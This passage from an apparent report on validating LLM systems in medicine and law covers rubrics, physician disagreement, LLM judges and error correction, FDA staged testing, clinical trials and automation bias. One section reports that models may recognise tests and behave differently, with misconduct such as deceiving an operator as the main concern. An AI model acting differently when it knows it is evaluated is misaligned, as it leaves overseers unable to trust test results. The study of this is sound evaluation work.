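An organisation that has already decided what to do may invite people to participate only so that it appears to have listened. The best protection is to involve people before the requirements are final and to keep a record that outsiders can check. For each requirement that a patient or nurse proposes, the developers can record whether they adopted it, which test now covers it, or why they refused. A hospital could also let its patient panel decide which failures count as severe. If no proposal ever changes the requirements or the test, the participation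 is probably just for show.

### How experts write a rubric

Once a hospital has decided which failures matter, adjudicators need instructions for recognising them. For free-text answers, these are often a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion has a positive or negative point value, and a grader marks it as met or not met. Doctors wrote separate criteria for each conversation.

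A rubric for one discharge summary might look like this:

| Criterion | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Lists every medicine the patient should take at home | +8 |
| Tells the patient whom to call if the wound becomes red | +5 |
| Gives the date of the follow-up appointment | +2 |
| Tells the patient to stop a medicine that the doctor continued | −9 |

A draft that meets the three positive criteria and avoids the negative one gets 15 out of 15. A draft that meets all three but tells the patient to stop the wrong medicine gets 6 out of 15, or 40%. A draft whose only fault is leaving out whom to call gets 67%.

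To turn these scores into a failure rate, the hospital has to decide which drafts fail, for example any draft that meets a negative criterion or misses the first positive one. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with 2,500 cases, has a rule of this kind. Each case has 30 criteria, and an answer gets no credit unless it meets a minimum number of them, such as ten, that doctors helped to set.

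Other successors to HealthBench change who asks the questions or where the criteria come from. HealthBench Professional has 525 cases of clinicians asking for help with their work. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), HealthBench Professional's score adjusts for answer length, which can influence automated graders. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for giving no clear reason for weighting one point above another, and derives its own criteria from clinical guidelines. These are easier to trace, although guidelines don't cover everything that matters to a patient. *ExecRubrics* (2026) mentions similar rubrics for other professions and warns that people interpret vague criteria inconsistently.

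More seriously, a rubric can detect only the errors its authors thought of. A draft that lists every medicine but gives one at a hundred times the right dose would still get 15 out of 15 on the rubric above, because no criterion covers doses.

Farrow and colleagues tested how often grading with a rubric misses errors in medical answers. They had OpenAI's o3 answer questions from HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks. Another model inserted a single error into each answer, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction, and left the rest alone. An automated grader then scored both versions with the same rubric. The two versions often got the same score, especially when the rubric's writers couldn't have anticipated the error.

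An earlier part of the study used 490 pairs of correct and false answers to test which criteria were useful. Most of the useful ones asked the grader to check a specific medical fact. When the researchers removed such criteria from the most detailed rubrics, the share of tied scores on the hardest pairs rose from 3.6% to 39%. Adding criteria for known types of error and checking answers against retrieved sources both helped, but both also flagged some of the original answers. A hospital should therefore also have experts read some outputs without a rubric and note anything that worries them.

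### How often experts disagree

Even with a good rubric, experts often disagree about whether an answer meets it. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 doctors. These covered 29,511 cases in which at least two doctors judged whether the same answer met the same criterion. The doctors disagreed in 22.5% of the cases.

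The doctors marked the criterion as unmet in 23% of their judgements. Since nearly every case had exactly two doctors, both must have marked it as unmet in about 12% of cases, and at least one in about 34%. If an unmet criterion counted as a failure, a hospital could report a failure rate of about 12% by requiring both doctors to mark it as unmet, or about 34% by requiring only one, so it needs to choose the rule before it sees the results.

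Differences in how strict the doctors were overall explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements, and removing the votes of seven outlying doctors reduced disagreement by just 0.06 percentage points. The criterion they were applying explained another 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance, and neither the medical specialty nor the wording of the answer predicted it well. Doctors mostly agreed about clearly good answers and split over borderline ones.

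The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded as when nothing was uncertain. They were no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. Giving adjudicators the full record should therefore help, but probably not much, since missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Reviewers can agree much more often when the question is narrower. The two DoseBench annotators rarely disagreed, because they were comparing a dose with a printed label. Judging how much an error matters is harder. Farrow and colleagues inserted errors and asked pairs of clinical reviewers whether each one would change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. The two reviewers agreed on only 69.2% of the errors.

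For the discharge summaries, two adjudicators could judge each draft independently, and a third could decide when they disagree. The hospital should publish the number of disagreements along with the failure rate. For severe harms, it may prefer to count a draft as a failure if either adjudicator objects.

### Automated judges

Expert time is expensive, so developers increasingly use an LLM as the judge. HealthBench uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which agrees with doctors about as often as doctors agree with each other (55% to 75% of the time in both cases). *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) cites a similar result from MedHELM, another medical benchmark, where agreement between a jury of LLMs and clinicians was 0.47 (1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.43 among clinicians.

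These results show that an LLM can replace one more doctor on a panel without making agreement worse, but not that its judgements are right. Zhao points out that agreement between judges can't reveal a bias they share. LLM judges are known to favour longer answers and text like their own. If the doctors also preferred longer answers, they and the LLM would agree even where both were wrong.

Even an accurate judge can badly distort a low failure rate. Suppose the discharge tool fails on 1% of summaries, and the judge catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of good summaries. Out of 10,000 summaries, the judge flags 80 of the 100 failures and 198 of the 9,900 good ones. The measured failure rate is therefore 278 in 10,000, or 2.8%, nearly three times the true rate, and about 71% of the flags are false alarms.

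If the developers fixed every failure, the true failure rate would fall from 1% to zero, but the rate reported by the judge would fall only from 2.8% to 2%. At high failure rates, the judge reports too few failures, because the failures it misses outnumber its false alarms. If the tool failed on 20% of summaries, the same judge would report 17.6%.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

Rogan and Gladen published a correction for errors of this kind in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. Written for failures, it is:

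true failure rate = (reported rate − f) ÷ (c − f)

Here c is the share of failures that the judge catches, and f is the share of good outputs that it wrongly flags. In the example, (2.78% − 2%) ÷ (80% − 2%) = 1%.

The hospital has to estimate c and f from an audited sample, a set of outputs labelled by both the judge and the experts. When failures are rare, a small error in f has a large effect on the corrected failure rate. If the audit put f at 1.5% instead of 2%, the corrected rate would be 1.6%, and if it put f at 2.5%, the rate would be 0.4%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrected estimates can become unstable when the audited sample is small.

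The hospital can calculate the sample size it needs from Lee and colleagues' formula for the uncertainty. To estimate the 1% failure rate to within half a percentage point with 95% confidence, experts would need to audit about 5,300 randomly chosen summaries, even if the judge had labelled an unlimited number of others. If they ignored the judge and just counted failures, they would need only about 1,500, so using a judge this inaccurate adds to their work. Lee and colleagues find that judges can save expert time in other conditions, depending on the judge's two error rates and how often the system fails.

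Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, reach a similar conclusion for a hospital that wants to show only that its failure rate is below some limit, say 2%. At a true rate of exactly 2%, the judge in the example would flag 3.6% of summaries. Their method lowers the passing mark to allow for uncertainty about c and f. With 1,000 audited summaries and 10,000 judged ones, the mark is about 2.7%, so the tool would narrowly fail because the judge flags 2.8%. But the experts would find about ten failures on average among the 1,000 audited summaries. That gives an upper confidence bound of 1.7%, which is below the 2% limit, so the experts' count would support the claim without the judge.

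The judge is more useful for deciding which summaries the experts read. Suppose they check all 278 summaries it flagged and find the 80 real failures. They then check a random 1,000 of the 9,722 it passed and find two more. Scaling those two up to all 9,722 gives about 19 missed failures, for a total of 99 in 10,000, or 1.0%. This takes 1,278 expert reviews and gives a margin of error of roughly 0.3 percentage points. A purely random sample would need about 3,600 reviews for the same margin. The experts can't skip the summaries the judge passed, because only those provide information about the failures it misses.

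The hospital also needs a new audited sample if it replaces the model that writes its summaries, as with the certificates for safety judges. The correction still works if failures become more or less common, as long as c and f stay the same. But c and f may change with the model, because a judge that recognises one model's mistakes may miss another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* therefore treats sharing error rates between models as a key risk.

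All of these methods treat the experts' labels as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that the experts agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disputes. Such a procedure can resolve a disagreement between two doctors, but it can't reveal a failure that neither of them recognises. If no adjudicator knows that "once" means "eleven" in Spanish, they will accept "take once a day" as a good instruction, and the corrected failure rate will not include the error.

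## Validating the system in the domain where it will be used

Reliable adjudicators can tell a hospital how often its system failed on the test cases, but not whether those cases resemble those of its patients. Domain validation therefore tests the deployed system with the tasks, users and conditions of actual use. Giving the system to patients would be the most realistic test but also the most dangerous, so testers usually work in stages. Each stage removes a difference between the test and real use, and a system that does badly at one stage does not advance to the next.

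The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, described such a sequence in August 2026 in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. This is a discussion paper, not guidance. The FDA says the paper proposes no policy change, sets no expectations about evidence, and leaves open whether existing law allows what it discusses. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, says that formal policy could take months or years and that the FDA doesn't specify how much testing each level of risk would need. The agency has received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

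### Benchmarking the finished product

The sequence starts with benchmarking, which runs the device through many prepared cases without involving patients. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the FDA would test "the final user-facing device", not just the foundation model, which is the general-purpose LLM inside it. The two can perform very differently. Even with a good model, the device will give bad answers if its retrieval system finds the wrong drug label, while a filter that blocks forbidden doses may let a device with a weak model do well.

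A benchmark result, like a safety judge's certificate, applies only to the configuration that was tested. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, warns that even an updated set of documents can change a product's behaviour.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, lists ten benchmarking elements. Three concern safety, four clinical skill, two generalisation, and one the ability to act through other software. Developers would choose the elements that fit their device. For the medicines assistant, the tests might look like this:

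| Element | Example of a test |
| --- | --- |
| Recognising emergencies | Sends someone who has swallowed a whole packet of paracetamol to hospital, but not someone who took one tablet an hour early |
| Staying within scope | Doesn't start diagnosing a rash after a long chat, but still answers ordinary dosing questions |
| Admitting uncertainty | Tells the patient when experts disagree or the guidance may be out of date |
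| Clinical knowledge | Knows which common medicines are unsafe with ibuprofen |
| Gathering information | Asks about liver disease and other products before permitting a dose |
| Calculation | Works out a child's dose from her weight, and queries a toddler who weighs 200 kg |
| Communication | Gives an answer that a patient with little medical vocabulary understands |
| Robustness | Reaches the same decision on repeated runs and in other wordings |
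| Subgroups | Does as well for people who write in dialect or have limited literacy |
| Acting through tools | Waits for a pharmacist's approval before ordering a repeat prescription |

Several of the elements penalise errors in both directions. A device that refuses too many questions fails on scope, and one that sends everyone to the emergency department also does harm. A developer therefore cannot pass with a device like the program that answers "no" to every DoseBench question.

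According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the device's maker would have to set the scope of testing, the scoring rubrics, the adjudicators and the pass marks in advance. The adjudicators, including any LLMs, would be independent of the maker and the model's developer. In *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), Lenz objects that the FDA doesn't discuss how makers should write the requirements that the pass marks are based on.

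The FDA modelled this approach on how clinicians earn their licences, since they aren't tested on every case they might meet. The main problems with testing on a representative sample are that nobody can draw a random sample of use before use begins, and that such a sample would contain very few emergencies. The FDA gives a different reason, which is that users can ask so many things, and the device can answer in so many ways, that a representative test might not be feasible. Variety alone isn't really the obstacle, because for randomly chosen questions the zero-failure rule gives the same limit whether patients could ask a million different questions or infinitely many.

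The comparison with doctors also has a weakness. A doctor's exam results are evidence about cases the exam leaves out because human skills tend to go together. A doctor who can explain a drug's daily limit will almost certainly notice a single dose that is twice as large as it should be. GPT-4o-mini checked the daily limit for paracetamol correctly but still approved the double dose. High marks on nine elements are therefore weaker evidence about the tenth for an LLM than for a doctor.

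### Why a model may do better on tests than in use

Benchmark scores can be too high because of contamination, which occurs when a model's training text included the test questions, often with their answers. Developers train LLMs on much of the public internet, so this can happen without anyone intending it. If a model has memorised a share c of the questions and gets a share a of the others right, its score is:

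c + (1 − c) × a

A model that has memorised 20% of a test and gets 70% of the rest right scores 76%. It would look better than an uncontaminated model that scores 74%, although it would do worse on new questions.

According to Innolitics, the FDA names contamination, unrepresentative questions and saturation as problems with public benchmarks. A benchmark is saturated when nearly every model gets close to full marks, so the scores no longer separate good models from better ones.

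Testers can look for contamination by writing new questions of the same kind. If the model does much worse on them, it has probably memorised some of the old ones, though the new questions may be harder. Fresh, private questions avoid contamination at first, but they don't stay private for ever. A hospital that tests a rented model over the internet sends the provider a copy of its questions, so it needs a contract that forbids training on them.

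Fresh questions don't help if a model recognises it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. In 2026, OpenAI (in its system card for GPT-6.2) and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) both reported signs that models recognise tests. Test cases often contain clues, such as invented names, unusually complete case histories, or dilemmas that seem too neat to be real.

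Suppose the medicines assistant approves 0.5% of forbidden doses when a question is worded like an exam question and 2% when it is worded like a message from a patient. A test made of exam-style questions would understate the failure rate for patient messages fourfold. Adding more of these questions would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the error. Testers could instead write each dosing problem in both forms and compare the results, or use real messages.

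A model may recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. Most of the evidence also concerns tests of misconduct, such as whether a model will deceive its operator, and a model has less obvious reason to change how it calculates a dose. But testers often rely on a model's written reasoning to learn that it has recognised a test, so they may miss cases where the model doesn't write that it has.

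### Five steps from old records to live patients

Since benchmarks may not predict how a device will do in a clinic, the FDA discusses five ways to confirm the result, in rising order of rigour and of exposure for patients. It doesn't suggest that every device needs all five. They differ mainly in where the cases come from and in whether the system's replies can affect anyone:

| Step | Source of the cases | Can replies change what the user says next? | Can outputs affect a patient's care? |
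| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrospective evaluation | Past patients | No | No |
| Shadow deployment | Current patients | No | No |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors | Yes | No |
| Clinician adjudication | Real patients | Depends on how testers collect the cases | Depends on how testers collect the cases |
| Prospective study | Current patients | Yes | Usually |

For a retrospective evaluation, the hospital could give the assistant the questions that patients sent to its pharmacists last year. Experts would then count the failures and compare the assistant's answers with the pharmacists' answers. This can reveal problems that no benchmark author thought of, such as a discontinued brand that older patients still have at home. The FDA would let developers add synthetic cases where real ones are scarce, though these bring back the difference between test questions and real ones that this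 step is supposed to remove.

Records of past conversations are a poor way to test a conversational assistant. Suppose a patient mentioned her liver disease only because the pharmacist asked. If the testers give the assistant the whole exchange, it receives a fact that it might never have asked for. If they give it only her first message, they can't know what she would have said next. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* points out that a new model may reply differently from the old one, which changes what the user says next, so a major update may require new data from interactive tests.

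In shadow deployment, the system answers current questions while staff work as usual and nobody responsible for care sees its output. Testers can measure delays, crashes and missing records as well as failures. A pharmacy that receives 300 questions a day would collect 4,200 in two weeks. If each question came from a different patient and experts found no failures in the answers, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be about 0.07%. The review would take 350 hours. Because the messages are real, they also contain fewer clues that the system is being tested. But shadow deployment can't show whether a patient would misunderstand an answer or whether a pharmacist would catch a mistake, because neither reads the answers.

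Standardised patients are actors who learn a case and present it consistently, as they do in medical schools. Tests with them can show whether the assistant asks about other medicines, how soon it recognises an emergency, and what an ordinary listener takes away from the conversation. Testers get this interaction by using actors instead of real patients. An actor has no pain or fear, and she may mention important facts more readily than a patient would because she has learned which ones matter. A hospital can also afford only a limited number of scripts. Tests with actors and shadow deployment therefore complement each other, and success in one can't replace the other.

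Clinician adjudication changes how outputs are judged more than which cases are used. Qualified clinicians assess the system's outputs on real cases, sometimes without knowing whether a colleague or the device produced them. When a question has no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with either the consensus of a panel or a "median clinician in practice". This choice can determine whether the device passes. Suppose a panel finds fault with 2% of the assistant's answers and 3% of the median pharmacist's. The assistant does better than the median pharmacist, but it would fail if the hospital allowed departures from the panel's consensus on only 1% of questions.

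A prospective study follows patients or staff from the time they start to use the system and measures outcomes that the researchers chose in advance. Ideally, the researchers choose at random who uses it, since otherwise keener staff or healthier patients might account for any difference. This is the only step that can show whether the system helps anyone. It does not cover later versions of the system, other hospitals, or harms too rare for a study of its size to detect. Lenz expects sample sizes and statistical analysis to be the main challenge, and the FDA has asked for advice on both.

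### What happens when the public uses a model

The best evidence that a model's good results in tests without users may not carry over to use by real people comes from a randomised study in the UK. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 adults everyday medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache or a persistent cough. Participants had to choose a course of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they thought relevant. They were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website.

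Three doctors had written ten new scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions. The researchers first gave the scenarios directly to the models, and then compared this with what happened when people did the asking:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
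| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names a relevant condition when talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one, although fewer than half of that group succeeded. Model users chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group.

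Most of the models' knowledge was thus lost in two places. The first loss occurred during the conversation. On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when they received the full scenario, but only 69% of the time in conversation, partly because participants left out information. In 16 of 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those 16 the participant never added more. The second loss, from 69% to under 34.5%, occurred after the model had named a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only about a third were correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the correct ones.

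The models also made their own mistakes in conversation. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one received the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these results. They selected 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark made from medical licensing exams. For some scenarios, models scored above 80% on the matching questions, while people using the same models scored below 20% on the scenario itself. Tests with simulated patients predicted the results little better. When another LLM played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, nearly twice as often as real people, and its success rate on each scenario was unrelated to theirs. It usually chose the right course of action in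 all ten runs of a scenario or in none, whereas real people's choices varied. These findings are a warning for developers who want to replace human testers with the "virtual patient avatars" that the FDA's paper mentions for benchmarking.

The study has important limits. The participants weren't ill, and someone with a real headache can describe it without having to find the details in a written scenario. The study also used only ten scenarios. Each group gave 600 responses, 60 per scenario. If the correlation between responses to the same scenario were 0.1, those 600 would contain as much information about medical problems in general as 87 independent responses. The comparison between groups is more reliable than that figure suggests, because every group worked on the same ten scenarios.

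The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, so the models are also old. Newer models may ask better questions and give clearer recommendations. Bean and colleagues expect them to do better on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether real users would benefit. The 34.5% is therefore not a reliable estimate for a current system. The study is much stronger evidence that a hospital has to measure its users' success directly, because neither exam scores nor simulations predicted it.

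### A randomised trial in Kenyan clinics

Professional users should be better than the public at giving a model the relevant facts. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested this on a large scale with AI Consult, an LLM tool built into its medical records. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes an early version that used GPT-4 and worked only when a clinician pressed a button. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested a version that showed advice automatically as clinicians wrote their notes. Clinicians were free to ignore the advice.

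The trial included 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The patients saw clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers randomised the 103 officers rather than the patients, because an officer who had learned something from the tool would still know it when treating the next patient without the tool. Experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

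Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial didn't establish a difference in either direction. The raw rates could be misleading if treatment fails more often at some clinics than at others, because the groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. One clinic had 585 patients in the control group and 90 in the tool group, while another had 401 and 1,088.

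The tool did much better on other measures. In a review of 2,000 visits, officers with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis, an appropriate treatment plan and a comprehensive note. An earlier project with nearly the same tool, covering 40,000 visits to Penda's clinics, also found better records and fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. A hospital that looked only at these results would probably have expected the tool to help more patients recover.

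There are several possible reasons why they didn't measurably do so. About 98% of the control group's treatments succeeded, which left little room for improvement. Expert reviewers also depend on the notes, and a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make care look more improved than it is. The tool may also have helped by too little for the trial to detect. Even ignoring similarities between patients of the same officer, a trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2% to about 1.25%, but would often miss a smaller one.

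According to *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026), a change in notes is easier to attribute to an LLM than a change in deaths, which matters more but has many other possible causes. Deaths are also rare in primary care. The trial recorded 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. By the zero-failure rule, the trial can at best rule out a rate of serious harm from the tool above about one in 1,560 patients. Agweyu and colleagues mention simulations in which detecting modest differences in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

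By the time a trial is published, a hospital will also usually be considering a newer model than the one tested. Agweyu and colleagues published their results 11 months after enrolling the last patient, and Bean and colleagues published almost 16 months after the last conversation in their study. The hospital can repeat the benchmarks and the retrospective evaluation on the new version within days, but these tests were the worst at predicting what happened with real users. The trials can still help the hospital choose what to measure, such as whether patients leave out symptoms, and judge how large a benefit to expect.

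### Legal research tools

Law has no outcome measure comparable to 14-day treatment failure. Most disputes settle, so lawyers often never learn from a court whether their research was right. Validation in law therefore depends more on experts who check the system's answers and their sources.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), the best-known measurement, tested products that lawyers were already paying for. The researchers put 202 questions about US law to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two largest legal publishers. The companies had advertised the tools' use of retrieval as a way to avoid or greatly reduce invented citations. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or wrongly claimed that a source supported it. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%, compared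 with 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval.

Retrieval clearly helped, but a tool could still cite a real judgment that didn't support its claim, or one that a later court had overruled. The researchers had to read the sources to find these errors.

Many of their questions were deliberately difficult, and some rested on a false premise. The rates are therefore benchmark results on a deployed system, not failure rates for an ordinary law firm. They also date from 2024, and both companies have since released tools with newer models. In October 2025, the testing company Vals AI found that ChatGPT and legal research tools from three smaller companies all did better than a group of lawyers on a set of US legal questions. The comparison didn't include the current Lexis or Westlaw products, so it doesn't give an error rate for them.

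A firm could test a tool in conditions closer to its own use by running it on closed cases and comparing the results with the research its lawyers relied on. This test would need to use the law as it stood at the time, since a tool that correctly cites a later judgment would otherwise seem to disagree with the lawyers. The firm could then run the tool on new cases, at first without letting anyone use the answers.

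### How many medical devices reach the last step

Few AI devices have gone through the whole sequence. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, reviewed every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025 and searched for trials and publications:

| | Devices | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cleared or approved | 1,357 | 100% |
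| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Posted the trial's results | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital | 3 | 0.2% |

These figures cover all AI devices, not only those that use language models. The search also ended 18 days before the FDA cleared a device from the company UpDoc. According to Innolitics, an LLM in this device handles the conversation with the patient, and a fixed protocol makes the decisions. This design limits what the LLM has to get right, and developers can test the protocol as ordinary software.

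A device without a registered trial may still have been tested. For software that measures the size of a heart on a scan, a comparison with experts' measurements on old scans may be quite good evidence, because the user does little more than read a number. This kind of comparison would be much weaker evidence for a device that talks to patients, since most of the failures in Bean and colleagues' study happened during the conversation or after it.

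Lunde blames the gap partly on money and on the difficulty of running trials at several hospitals. Another cause is that makers can often get a device cleared by showing that it is similar to one already on the market. If the older device never had a trial of patient outcomes either, the comparison can't supply the missing evidence.

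## How far human review makes up for model errors

A system that fails too often on its own may still be acceptable if a professional corrects its mistakes before they affect anyone. Hung and colleagues proposed this for medicine and law. They built on a 2020 argument by the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman that automation and human control are separate dimensions, so a system can have a lot of both. For example, a tool can write an entire discharge summary while a doctor still decides whether it goes to the patient.

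In the proposed design, the system first shows the source text it used, so that the user can see the evidence for each statement. The user then approves the output, edits it, or asks the model for a new version. Hung and colleagues did not test how many errors users would catch this way.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose the discharge tool fails on 2% of summaries and the doctors who sign them catch 60% of those failures. The failure rate after review is 2% × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8%. For 10,000 summaries, other catch rates would give:

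| Catch rate | Failures caught | Failures that reach patients | Failure rate after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 40 | 160 | 1.6% |
| 60% | 120 | 80 | 0.8% |
| 90% | 180 | 20 | 0.2% |

A catch rate is only meaningful for a particular set of failures. Suppose half of the 200 failures are obvious, such as a summary for the wrong patient, and doctors catch 95% of them. The other half are plausible, such as a slightly wrong dose, and doctors catch 25% of them. The overall catch rate is 60%. If the developers then fix all the obvious failures, the tool's failure rate halves to 1%, but the catch rate falls to 25%, and the number of failures that reach patients falls only from 80 to 75.

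A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If two doctors each caught 60% of failures independently, 0.32% of summaries would still be wrong. In this example, both are bad at spotting plausible errors, so the figure is about 0.56%.

Reviewers can also spoil good outputs. If p is the tool's failure rate, c the catch rate and w the share of good outputs that reviewers make wrong, then:

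failure rate after review = p(1 − c) + (1 − p)w

If a model gets 2% of cases wrong and reviewers correct 60% of those errors, review does more harm than good once reviewers wrongly change more than about 1.2% of the model's correct answers, assuming all errors are equally serious.

### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

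The doctors who were offered the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). These scores average all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap on those three was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted the model, so the effect on doctors who read the bad advice may have been larger. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

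Experience gives reviewers some protection against following a model's wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms using what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

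In both studies the researchers chose the errors, which may be easier or harder to spot than those a real model makes. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, instead measured how doctors responded to a model's own mistakes. They built CORA, a retrieval system for dermatology, using Meta's Llama-4 Scout. Forty-six doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could change their own.

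The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and only one doctor did worse with CORA than without it. But the published counts also show how the doctors performed as reviewers:

| CORA's answer | Doctor's first answer | Decisions | Doctor's final answer right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Right | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |

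CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and the doctors ended with the right answer in 31 of them, a catch rate of 34%. They also ended with a wrong answer in 67 decisions where CORA was right. Although CORA helped the doctors, their review increased the total number of errors from 92 for CORA alone to 128.

The table also shows that CORA's errors were related to the doctors' errors. CORA was wrong in 20% of the decisions where the doctor's first answer was wrong, but in only 9% of those where it was right. The help is therefore least reliable on the questions where reviewers need it most.

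This was a hard test of review, because the doctors couldn't consult textbooks or colleagues and had no patient to examine. A doctor who signs a discharge summary usually knows the patient and can open the record, so she may catch far more than 34% of failures.

### Whether sources help

Showing sources is central to Hung and colleagues' proposal, and in this experiment it both helped and misled doctors. When a doctor was wrong and CORA was right, the doctor adopted CORA's answer 77% of the time if at least one citation seemed to support it, and 34% of the time otherwise. When the doctor was right and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in only 8 of 23 decisions if at least one citation seemed to support CORA's answer, compared with 23 of 25 if none did.

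The last two figures come from few decisions. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign good and bad citations at random, so citations may have seemed more convincing on questions that were harder anyway. Still, a plausible explanation is that a passage can be about the right disease and drug without establishing that the answer is correct. The researchers suggest testing interfaces that show whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject.

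Other kinds of explanation have not reliably solved the problem either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even with visual explanations.

Sources help reviewers least with omissions. If a summary leaves out a blood thinner, it contains no statement about the drug that a doctor could check. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on requests for advice that family doctors and other generalists send to specialists. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. To find an omission, a reviewer has to work out independently what the answer should contain, which can take almost as long as writing it.

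Reviewing consultation notes raises a similar difficulty. *One note in three* (2026) audited 565 notes by three commercial AI scribes, which draft notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and confirmed 618 errors. In one consultation, the clinician proposed a treatment and then explicitly retracted it, but two of the products recorded it as given. The signing clinician can catch this error only by remembering the conversation or playing it back.

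### What busy reviewers do

*How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes a pilot in which an AI tool drafted hospital summaries for 100 admissions. Junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI drafts than of those written by doctors, but the senior doctors who reviewed the notes flagged more inaccuracies in the AI drafts. A hospital therefore shouldn't take a low edit rate as evidence that a tool is accurate, because reviewers may be missing its errors.

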